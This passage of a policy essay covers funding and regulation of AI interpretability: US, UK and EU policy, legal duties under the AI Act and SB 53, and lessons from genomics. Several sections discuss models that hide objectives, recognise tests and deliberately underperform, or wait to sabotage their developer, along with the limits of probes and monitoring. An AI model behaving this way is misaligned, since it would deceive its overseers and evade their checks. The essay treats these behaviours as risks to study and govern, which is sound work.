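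The firm's other arguments may have had more influence. The committee quoted the firm's warning about a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies, and concluded that the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate, was "real and growing". But the committee heard similar warnings from others, including a Cambridge professor of machine learning, so we can't tell how much the firm's evidence contributed.

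The Lords also thought some improvements were "highly likely" within three years, by early 2027, in a group of research areas that included interpretability. Researchers have already fulfilled this forecast, but it was almost certain to come true because it required so little progress.

The claim's influence is harder to trace in Washington. Biden had already signed his order when the letter arrived. The Senate AI Working Group heard from more than 150 experts across its forums, including Casado. In February 2024 Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, still called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview reported in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). This suggests that the firm hadn't yet got what it wanted.

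President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-source models. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) welcomed the change. Yet the administration also stated in the plan that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are poorly understood. The firm got much of the policy it had asked for from officials who evidently did not believe its claim about the black box, and arguments about competition and China may have been enough to persuade them.

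### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The US government was funding research on the black box well before this dispute. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted models that people could understand, with little loss of accuracy. It also wanted users to trust the models to the right degree, which sometimes means trusting them less.

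Some teams worked on data analysis, where an analyst must decide whether to act on what software flags in an image or video. Others worked on autonomous systems, whose operators need to know why a machine chose a course of action. Each team built a model that produced explanations, designed an interface to present them and tested the result on people. Psychologists advised on what makes an explanation useful.

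The tests typically compared people who saw only a system's decisions with people who also saw explanations. Researchers measured how well users did their task, how well they could predict the system, and how much they liked and trusted it. David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and several colleagues wrote in a 2021 retrospective that more than 12,000 people took part in the studies, most of them without a researcher supervising.

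Users preferred systems that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't always improve their performance. Explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of understanding them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Gunning and colleagues also concluded that no single method suits everyone, because a developer and a soldier need different explanations of the same decision.

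People can like explanations that don't help them. Suppose an AI answers 80 out of 100 cases correctly, so a user who always follows it also gets 80 right. If explanations help the user correct 10 of the AI's 20 mistakes but also lead the user to reject 4 correct answers, the user gets 86 right. If the explanations only make every answer sound more convincing, the user still gets 80 right but may well report being happier with the system.

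DARPA's question was narrower than the one Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to answer. For DARPA's purpose, an explanation succeeds if it helps an analyst reject bad advice, even if it leaves out most of what the model computed. The same explanation might not reveal that a model was hiding something. The warning about convincing explanations still applies to tools such as natural language autoencoders.

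### The 2025 Action Plan

In the Action Plan, the Trump administration called for breakthroughs in AI interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It reasoned that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and therefore hard to rely on in military uses where lives are at stake.

The plan put DARPA in charge of a new technology development programme, working with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It also asked for these subjects to be priorities in the next national plan for AI research. Several departments were to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

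The administration did not set a budget for the plan, so the plan alone is not evidence that the government spent more on interpretability. Before a research priority leads to grants, the White House budget office tells agencies to follow it, the agencies ask Congress for money, Congress decides how much to give them, and the agencies then start programmes. Other priorities can displace it at each step.

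The plan's passage on interpretability doesn't mention the Explainable AI programme, although DARPA had finished running it only four years earlier. DARPA's staff may have remembered its lessons anyway. Those lessons would be relevant, because the plan's concern with commanders who can't predict their systems is closer to Explainable AI than to the search for deceptive models. A programme that followed the retrospective would test its explanations on their intended users, with difficult tasks and cases where the AI is wrong.

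### The case for public funding

A group of academics had lobbied for something like this in Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the government's consultation on the plan. They argued that "Interpretability is the Key to AI Leadership" and that many ambitious AI applications cannot be built while AI systems remain black boxes.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, makes a more detailed version of this case. It starts from two forecasts made in the same year. Amodei put reliable interpretability five to ten years away, while Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AI with human-level abilities could arrive as early as 2027. If both forecasts are right, the government will have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and slowing down while rivals catch up. The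 memo proposes speeding up interpretability research to avoid that choice.

The author makes three recommendations:

- **Fund basic research.** The government should make interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national AI research plan. Congress could then pay for grants, prizes and tax credits, and agencies could promise to be the first buyers of new interpretability tools.
- **Sign research agreements.** Agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations should work together to attack AI systems used in high-stakes settings, then use interpretability to help fix the weaknesses they find.
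- **Prefer interpretable systems when buying AI.** An agency comparing two products should count a lack of understanding of a system's inner workings as a cost.

The memo also describes two problems that interpretability might fix. Researchers can already edit a model to correct an outdated fact or remove a memorised secret, but both edits tend to damage the model's other abilities. If researchers knew how the model stores what it has learned, they might do less damage. They might also find out why jailbreaks work. Developers currently discover jailbreaks by trial and error.

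These are sensible things to fund, and the author admits that research offers no guarantees and that a safety strategy needs other methods too. The timetable is less convincing. A national research plan sets priorities for the next three to five years, so a plan adopted in 2025 would end between 2028 and 2030. Since Congress also has to approve the money, much of the new research would appear after the date that makes it urgent. Public funding could still produce a working method sooner, but the government would probably have to make its difficult choice before that method was ready.

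Another problem with the purchasing preference is that an agency can't favour the more interpretable system without a way to compare systems. The author suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could develop standard measures, but concedes that this may be premature. Amodei advised against requiring scans for much the same reason. If the measure is bad, a preference does less harm than a legal requirement, since an agency can still buy the other product. But companies would still have a reason to improve their score, whether or not anyone understood their models better. The author names DARPA as a possible funder but doesn't discuss its earlier programme, whose studies would have been useful here because they show that the value of an explanation depends on the user and the task.

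The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar case with much lower expectations. In *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), the group says a complete understanding of the most advanced models is unlikely. It cites a component that researchers had labelled "starts with the letter S" but that often failed to activate on the word "short". The group still wants public funding for interpretability through NSF, DARPA and CAISI, because partial evidence can reveal risks and government can support work that companies have no commercial reason to do.

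### British funding

The UK has put substantial sums into AI safety, but the main announcements don't list interpretability separately. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described the taskforce's purpose as building the country's AI capability and encouraging the use of safe models. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute's tests of models' written reasoning have given developers a new reason to want interpretability.

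The institute launched a more specific fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It started with £15 million from the institute and its partners, which include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Interpretability is one of about a dozen research areas it supports, alongside subjects such as game theory and cognitive science. Interpretability's share of the initial £15 million is therefore probably much smaller than the total.

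### Money alongside rules, or in place of them

Almost everyone in this history stood to gain from what they told governments. Andreessen Horowitz wanted fewer rules for the companies it invests in. In 2024 it also opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that it would hinder innovation and investment. The academics were asking for funding for their own field. Officials could respond to public worry about opaque AI by funding research, without imposing anything on an industry they wanted to grow.

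People with a stake in interpretability funding can still be right about it, and some people who had little to gain also supported it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, partly because the foundation could expand that field more easily than their own. They are also deeply pessimistic about interpretability, which they guess is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. People can therefore agree on funding interpretability while disagreeing completely about whether it will work in time, which makes funding it an easy policy to adopt.

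They disagree more about what should go with the money.

| Speaker | View of interpretability | Public money | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | Already solved | None requested for interpretability | Opposed limits on open-source AI and licences for developers |
| Federation of American Scientists | Uncertain, but worth the investment | Grants, prizes, tax credits and purchasing | Disclosure "could be helpful"; no mandate |
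| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Complete understanding unlikely, partial evidence valuable | Grants, government expertise and tax credits | Standard disclosures by developers |
| Trump administration, July 2025 | Poorly understood systems need breakthroughs | A DARPA-led programme, with no sum attached | Fewer rules on AI in general |

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes funding alongside regulation, though its disclosure rules would only require developers to report what they know. The Federation's memo leans toward funding instead of regulation. It presents slower deployment mainly as a way of losing to rivals, and research as the way to avoid it.

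The Trump administration's Action Plan combined research with deregulation. It told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when handing out certain federal funds. It justified these steps by the need to win a race with other countries, not by arguing that future interpretability would make rules unnecessary.

The British record is similarly unclear. In March 2023, a month before announcing the taskforce's funding, the government published a white paper that made "appropriate transparency and explainability" one of five principles for AI. The government asked existing regulators to take account of the principles and expected to make this a legal duty later. Some witnesses to the Lords inquiry criticised the government for putting off decisions on regulation. It defended its approach as flexible and good for innovation, reasons that would have applied even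 if nobody had been working on interpretability.

To show that funding replaced regulation, we would need evidence that officials considered a particular rule and dropped it because they expected research to make it unnecessary. The reasons the governments gave publicly contain no such evidence, though early drafts or advice to ministers might. Both governments might have avoided binding rules anyway, in which case the research money was a gain. The money may also have made inaction easier to defend. McLaren and Markusson argue that promises of carbon capture did this for governments reluctant to cut emissions.

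## Laws that require evidence interpretability cannot yet supply

A law can depend on interpretability without mentioning it. For example, it might require proof that a model has no hidden objective, which behavioural tests can't give. Some researchers argue that laws in Europe and California already presume such proof. The texts of these laws mostly require less, and companies can largely comply using today's methods, but compliance may then reveal little about the dangers that worried lawmakers.

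The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. One set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and another covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. California's SB 53, from September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models.

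| Provision | Main duty | Place of interpretability in the text | Could behavioural evidence be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output | Explanation features, "where applicable" | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | Enable human overseers to "correctly interpret" the output | "Interpretation tools and methods available", as an example | Probably, on the likelier reading |
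| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person it affects | Not named | Often, together with records of how the deployer decided |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the most capable models by state-of-the-art methods | Not named | Yes, for now |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Assess serious risks and give outside evaluators adequate access | Activations and gradients, as examples of access | Partly |
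| California SB 53 | Report on catastrophic-risk assessments and on critical incidents | None required | Yes |

### Explaining high-risk systems

Providers can satisfy Article 13 without explaining how a model works. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. If the system has no such ability, the provider apparently has nothing to describe. The instructions must also cover accuracy and foreseeable risks, which the provider can investigate by testing.

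Whether *Article 14* is stricter depends largely on what "interpret" means. Suppose a hospital's triage software gives a patient a score of 0.8. A nurse could interpret the score correctly by knowing that about eight in ten patients with that score needed urgent care, and that the software is unreliable for children. The provider can establish both facts from past cases. If "interpret" means knowing which computations produced the 0.8, nobody can do it reliably for a large neural network. The wording favours the nurse's kind of interpretation, since it refers only to "available" tools and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

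Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" (Commission's edition). BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, writes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. A bank might tell an applicant that software scored her application, an employee reviewed the score, and two missed payments counted heavily against her. The bank can check the claim about the missed payments by removing them from her record and running the software again.

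Explanations made this way can still mislead. Huang and Hooker describe their research on partial dependence plots, which insurers use to show how a model's predictions vary with one characteristic, such as age. For each age *a*, the software substitutes that age into all *n* customer records and averages the results:

PD(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*a*, *x*ᵢ),

where *f* is the model's prediction and *x*ᵢ is everything else in customer *i*'s record. The average includes combinations that hardly exist, such as a very young driver with decades of experience. The researchers modified a model's predictions for those combinations until the plot looked neutral on age. Its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same.

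In an invented example, an insurer's customers are spread evenly across four of the six combinations in the table, and the other two have no customers.

| | Short driving record | Medium record | Long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young driver | $900 | $800 | $300 (no customers) |
| Older driver | $1,100 (no customers) | $600 | $500 |

A quarter of the customers have short records, half have medium ones and a quarter have long ones. The plotted price for young drivers is (900 + 800 + 800 + 300) / 4 = $700. For older drivers it is (1,100 + 600 + 600 + 500) / 4, which is also $700. The plot is therefore flat, even though a young driver with a medium record pays $200 more than an older driver with the same record.

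These plots rely on a model's inputs and outputs, so the study doesn't show that anyone could fool a probe in the same way. But it shows why a regulator should check an explanation against real decisions before accepting it. In the example, comparing the prices charged to drivers with medium records would expose the difference without any need to look inside the model.

### Evaluating the most capable models

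*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires providers to evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also test the models' behaviour by trying to provoke misbehaviour. They can rely on an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance.

By using the phrase "state of the art", legislators avoided having to guess when interpretability would be ready. If probes became a normal part of good evaluation, a provider that left them out might no longer comply, even though the law hadn't changed.

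Someone still has to notice when interpretability can supply the required evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the models the Code covers, lacked the capacity to follow new developments. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted a dedicated unit to do this and regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years.

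Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognise that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". The Code is voluntary, but it comes closer to interpretability than Article 55 does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations under the Code must use methods that minimise deception by the model during testing. Signatories must also give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, such as to activations, gradients and chains of thought, according to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A gradient measures how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

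Evaluators could use this access to train a deception probe, but the access wouldn't let them determine how much to trust a clean result. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if their model is already proven comparably safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It requires developers to publish reports on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety checks and a way to shut a model down.

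### The gap between claims and checks

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that rules like these depend on evidence that outside evaluators can't obtain. Both work at the company Lexsi Labs. They examined 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary guidelines, a UN resolution and AI companies' own safety frameworks.

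For each instrument, they compared the access to a model that its accepted evidence requires with the access evaluators can usually get. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. Higher levels add documents, then activations and gradients, then the model's parameters and training data. A separate level covers states that use legal powers to inspect a model. They based their estimate of usual access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 with four organisations, including AISI and METR.

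An instrument was rated green if evaluators had enough access, amber if a special arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't have at scale. Sixteen of the 21 were amber. Three were red: SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire, was the only one rated partly green, because most of its claims concern things that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. The UN resolution received no rating.

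The authors acknowledge that the coding involved a lot of judgement. They checked only four instruments against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest, including the high-risk rules that they rated red. They gave SB 53 and Article 55 the same access code, behavioural evidence plus documents, but rated SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. They also coded the Code of Practice as behavioural, although its examples of access include activations and gradients.

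A larger problem with the rating of SB 53 is that the law, as Seth and Sankarapu describe it, does not seem to require developers to show that a model has no hidden objectives. They first describe a duty to report on risk assessments. They then infer that these reports mean something only if developers can show, for example, that a model gives no real help with making biological or nuclear weapons. Finally, they list the absence of hidden objectives among the claims "the statute requires". But a developer that honestly reported its tests and said it couldn't rule out a hidden objective would seem to comply with the duty they describe.

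The authors partly concede this. They distinguish complying with a law from verifying the underlying safety claim, and accept that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators who cannot be certain of an outcome often require a sound process instead. They object that Article 14 sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be, so a provider might satisfy it with a misleading picture of what the model attended to. That criticism is fair, but it means the article requires too little. A regulator could improve on it without any advance in interpretability by testing whether overseers make better decisions with the tool, as DARPA's researchers did.

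I think the paper's main finding needs rewording. These laws mostly don't demand proof that a dangerous model has no hidden objective, but people may treat compliance as that proof. The paper has a good name for the result, "fragile assurance", which means a safety claim that outsiders can't reproduce or that goes further than its evidence supports, though the claim may still be true.

Their point about access is better supported. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says that outside evaluators need to see inside models because some models recognise that they are being tested without saying so in their chain of thought. It warns that without this access, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of the AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Apollo would benefit from better access, but METR raised a similar concern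 about Anthropic's alignment assessment.

### What a clean result would be worth

Suppose evaluators do get access. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and falsely flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Imagine that a regulator has a test that works on whole models with a 95 percent catch rate, and uses it on 10,000 models, 5 percent of which hide a bad objective.

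The test flags 475 of the 500 bad models and misses 25. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones and clears 9,405. Of the 9,430 models with a clean result, 25 have a hidden objective:

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.27%.

A clean result lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 5 percent to about 0.27 percent, or roughly 1 in 380. About 83 percent of flagged models do have a hidden objective. If regulators could rely on these figures, they would have strong evidence.

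The 95 percent catch rate applies to the cases researchers used to build and check the test, which are usually models or responses they made deceptive on purpose. It may not hold for an objective that arose by accident.

| Share of real cases caught | Bad models missed, out of 500 | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 0.27% |
| 50% | 250 | 2.6% |
| 0% | 500 | 5.05% |

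In the last row, the chance goes up slightly because the false alarms remove some harmless models but none of the bad ones. The regulator can't tell which row applies.

The 0.27 percent figure is doubtful for other reasons too. The real probes assessed responses, so they could miss a model that kept a hidden objective for months without giving a deceptive response. Nobody knows whether the starting figure of 5 percent is right. If it were 20 percent, a clean result from the same test would leave a 1.2 percent chance that the model had a hidden objective. If a law rewarded passing the test, developers would also be tempted to train on it, which Amodei had warned against.

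### Making inspection good enough for a regulator

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer would supply three kinds of evidence: a probe; an experiment that changes activations to find which components cause a behaviour; and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside evaluator would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the evidence. The evaluator or an independent body would set minimum scores beforehand.

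This is sensible because another team will have tried to reproduce the evidence that a company reports about itself. The three methods could still miss the same problems if researchers developed them on the same artificial examples. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn more generally in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification schemes simplify real problems in ways that dishonest developers can exploit, and that people may then trust the schemes too much.

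The trial is also much narrower than the problem that inspired it, because it covers only claims evaluators can test on a set of examples, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Behavioural tests already provide useful evidence about refusals. A claim that the model has no hidden objective would need its own clear test before it could enter the trial, and nobody has an agreed one. The authors think probes and smaller experiments are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set is still out of reach for models with 405 billion or more, and the largest models are the main target of these laws.

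They nevertheless suggest that by 2028 a company's submission under Article 55 could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind. This is a promise about future interpretability, but if evaluators can't reproduce the evidence well enough, the authors want governments to narrow the safety claims they ask developers to support.

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, sets out eight requirements for audits that look inside models. Experts in a field such as medicine would define what counts as safe in that field. Technical auditors would find the relevant circuits and check that they cause the behaviour. They would then explain the findings in terms the experts understand, and estimate how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. If they corrected a fault, they would check that the correction lasted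 and hadn't damaged anything else.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight. Researchers can't yet find circuits automatically in large models, or translate circuits faithfully into an expert's concepts while measuring how much of the model's behaviour the translation covers. The second failure matters a lot for regulation. An auditor might correctly tell a hospital that a diagnostic model uses tumour size, but the hospital also needs to know whether tumour size accounts for 90 percent of the model's decisions or 20 percent.

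### Authorising a use without understanding the model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators shouldn't require an understanding of how an AI model works before approving it for use in areas such as health care, credit and criminal justice. They agree, however, that looking inside a model can reveal problems that tests miss.

Konrad and colleagues compare AI to a surgeon. A hospital relies on examinations, supervised practice, records of results and the power to withdraw permission to operate, without needing a theory of how the surgeon's brain works. It also authorises each surgeon for particular work, and they think AI should be authorised the same way because its abilities are so uneven. They cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on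 a task beyond the AI's abilities.

Understanding a model doesn't automatically make it behave safely. One clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard from a model's activations and how well the model's output reflected it. The model contained the information, but this often made no difference to what it told the user.

Their alternative has six requirements. Regulators would approve a system for a defined use, and outsiders would be able to check its results. Someone would monitor it after release, a named organisation would be responsible for it, and people could challenge its decisions. The approval would also include conditions for withdrawing it. Each requirement scores 1 if the developer or deployer has met and documented it, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

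VC = min(*v*₁, …, *v*₆).

A hospital system that met five requirements but had no monitoring would have an overall score of 0 and couldn't be approved, even though its average would be 0.83.

This approach seems better to me for most high-risk systems. If a triage tool starts missing sick children, a hospital that monitors it can find out and stop using it. The AI Act already works in a similar way, through documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release.

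Monitoring helps when failures are visible, fairly frequent and survivable, so it works much less well for a model that might be hiding something. A model waiting for one good opportunity to sabotage its developer would have an excellent record until then, and withdrawing permission afterwards might be too late. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here because a deceptive model, unlike a dishonest surgeon, can operate in thousands of places at once. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform, and propose a wider range of evaluators in response. This would help only if some evaluators could detect what others miss.

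Their approach also depends on a promise that institutions will do the monitoring. They cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 9 percent contained a plan or study for following the device's performance after release. Hospitals and manufacturers could improve on that without a scientific breakthrough, but a regulator who approves a product because monitoring is promised should still check that it happens.

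### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and by a year to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Garrigues noted in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that the change came at the last minute. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline.

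The official reason for the delay was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Standards turn a broad duty such as human oversight into steps a company can follow. The legislators expected compliance without standards to cost companies much more. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly describes the delay as a way to give companies the standards before they have to comply.

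None of the regulation's 47 recitals, the paragraphs that explain its purpose, mentions interpretability. A lack of interpretability methods might have made some standards harder to write, since a committee can't easily specify how to check that someone has "correctly" interpreted an output. But the legislators didn't give this as a reason for the postponement, and it wouldn't explain why national authorities were late.

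Lobbying may have influenced the change. The European Commission said that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems with putting the Act into practice, so complaints clearly reached the people drafting the change, but we can't tell from this how much they affected the result. The standards really were late, and a company that wanted a delay for other reasons could have cited this.

The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in another part, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* lists a separate start date of August 2, 2026. But the right applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

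Here the Act relied on a promise about standards, which were supposed to be ready by August 2026. When they weren't, legislators postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14 without changing their wording. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators agree to another delay.

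## Genomics: medicine promised for 2010

Most promises about interpretability are too recent to judge, but the deadline for an older promise about genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, has passed. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and it finished in 2003, two years early. The medicine its leaders expected to follow has come much more slowly.

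### The imagined patient

Francis Collins, who led the US government's part of the Human Genome Project, described an imagined medical appointment in 2010 in a lecture to Massachusetts doctors, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999). The patient, John, is 23 and has high cholesterol. He has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years, heart attacks run in his father's family, and his father died at 48. John takes 15 genetic tests for conditions doctors know how to prevent and declines 10 for conditions they don't. His results arrive a week later.

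| Condition | Risk compared with average | John's lifetime risk | Average risk this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5 times | 70% | 28% |
| Lung cancer | 6 times | 40% | about 7% |
| Colon cancer | 4 times | 23% | about 6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 times | 10% | about 33% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.4 times | 7% | about 18% |

John's doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which lower his risk of heart disease to normal. John plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45 and joins a support group that helps him stop smoking.

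In this story a handful of genes can multiply a person's risk. The heart disease result comes from only two. But the doctor already knew about John's cholesterol, his smoking and his father's early death, so an accurate test might have done little to change the advice about his heart and lungs.

Collins knew the science could be harder than this. He said common diseases involve "the small effects of many genes", that finding those genes was still a formidable task, and that new treatments would generally need many more years of research. He also described haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. A single change in one gene accounts for most cases, but finding it had not enabled doctors to predict who would become ill. Some people with the change suffer severe organ damage, while others have no detectable signs.

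The public heard fewer of these cautions. On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the genome and said, without giving a date, that it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, thought the research might bring cancer deaths down "to zero during our lifetimes". In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (2001), Collins and McKusick wrote that genetic prediction of disease would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so".

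### Testing the prediction

Researchers used genome-wide association studies to find the genes behind common diseases. In these studies, they examine hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs and look for versions, called variants, that are more frequent in people with a disease. By 2009 researchers had found hundreds of variants this way and could check whether the variants would do for real patients what Collins had imagined for John.

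In *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women*, Paynter, Chasman and colleagues (2010) counted how many risky versions of 101 genetic variants each of 19,313 healthy women carried. Earlier studies had linked these variants to heart disease or to contributing factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. Over a median follow-up of 12 years, 777 of the women had a heart attack, a stroke or another cardiovascular event.

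In these women, 72 of the 101 variants again showed the link that earlier researchers had reported. But about 30 in 1,000 women in the lowest-scoring third had an event within ten years, compared with only 37 in 1,000 in the highest-scoring third. Paynter and colleagues also calculated the c index, which is roughly how often a score ranks a woman who later has an event above one who doesn't. The genetic score had a c index of 0.523, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

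Adding the score to the risk factors that doctors already use didn't improve the prediction. A likely reason is that only 12 of the variants had a published link to cardiovascular disease itself. Most of the others affect things such as cholesterol, which a doctor can measure directly. Asking whether a parent had had a heart attack before 60 worked better than the DNA test. Women who said yes had about 45 percent more cardiovascular events, and the question still helped with prediction after accounting for other risk factors.

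The study covered only white women, most of them at low risk, and it weighted every variant equally because nobody had good estimates of their separate effects. Prediction might improve in other groups or with better scores, and *Genetic Markers Enhance Coronary Risk Prediction in Men* reports an improvement in men. Still, five years later, Smith, Ware and colleagues (2015) reviewed the field in *Current Applications of Genetic Risk Scores to Cardiovascular Outcomes and Subclinical Phenotypes* and found that genetic scores could predict heart disease but had limited clinical use beyond the traditional risk factors in many populations.

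### Why so many discoveries predicted so little

Height shows the problem most clearly because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited. About 80 percent of the variation in height between people comes from the added effects of their genes, a share called heritability. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) reported that studies of tens of thousands of people had linked at least 40 places in the genome to height, which together explained about 5 percent of the variation.

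A simple genetic score adds up the effects of the variants,

score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃ + …

where each *x* is the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each *β* is the effect of one copy. If a fraction *p* of the copies in the population are the version that adds height, that variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*² to the variation. Forty variants that explain 5 percent between them explain an average of 0.125 percent each. If *p* is one half and heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, one copy of such a variant adds about a third of a centimetre. Researchers with enough data can be certain that this effect is real, but it tells them almost nothing about how tall a particular person will be.

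A score that explains a fraction *R*² of the variation leaves a typical error of 7 × √(1 − *R*²) centimetres. The table applies this formula to later findings. The 2011 figure comes from *Identification, Replication, and Fine-Mapping of Loci Associated with Adult Height*, and the 2022 figures from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), a study of 5.4 million people.

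| What the score uses | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guess the average) | 0% | 7.0 cm |
| About 40 variants, 2009 | 5% | 6.8 cm |
| More than 180 variants, 2011 | about 10% | 6.6 cm |
| 12,111 variants, 2022, European ancestry | 40% | 5.4 cm |
| The same 12,111 variants, other ancestries | 10–20% | 6.3–6.6 cm |
| Everything inherited, if heritability is 80% | 80% | 3.1 cm |

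Between 2009 and 2022, the number of variants researchers had found grew about 300-fold, and the typical error fell by about a fifth. For people without European ancestry, the longer list did little better than the 2011 list had done overall.

Manolio and colleagues reported that five places in the genome explained half the heritability of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. But 18 explained only 6 percent for type 2 diabetes, and nine explained 2.8 percent for early heart attacks. They suggested that the rest might come from many more variants with even smaller effects, or from rare variants that the tests of the time missed. Genes might also interact, or family studies might have overstated heritability because relatives share surroundings as well as DNA.

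Even a real change in risk may not help a patient. *Deflating the Genomic Bubble* (Evans, Meslin and colleagues, 2011) gave the example of Crohn's disease, which affects about 1 in 1,000 Americans over a lifetime. A test result that doubles someone's estimated risk raises it to 1 in 500, and it is hard to see what the person should do differently. For very common diseases, nearly everyone should take precautions whatever their genes. The article also questioned the claim in John's story that his results persuade him to stop smoking, since there was little evidence that learning about a genetic risk changes people's habits for long. If it did, people with good results might become careless.

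### The decisions that used the promise

The promise helped justify the project's $3 billion budget, which was a good investment in research whether or not anyone could predict heart disease. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), Collins estimated that the search for the cystic fibrosis gene, which ended in 1989, had cost $50 million. He thought that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days.

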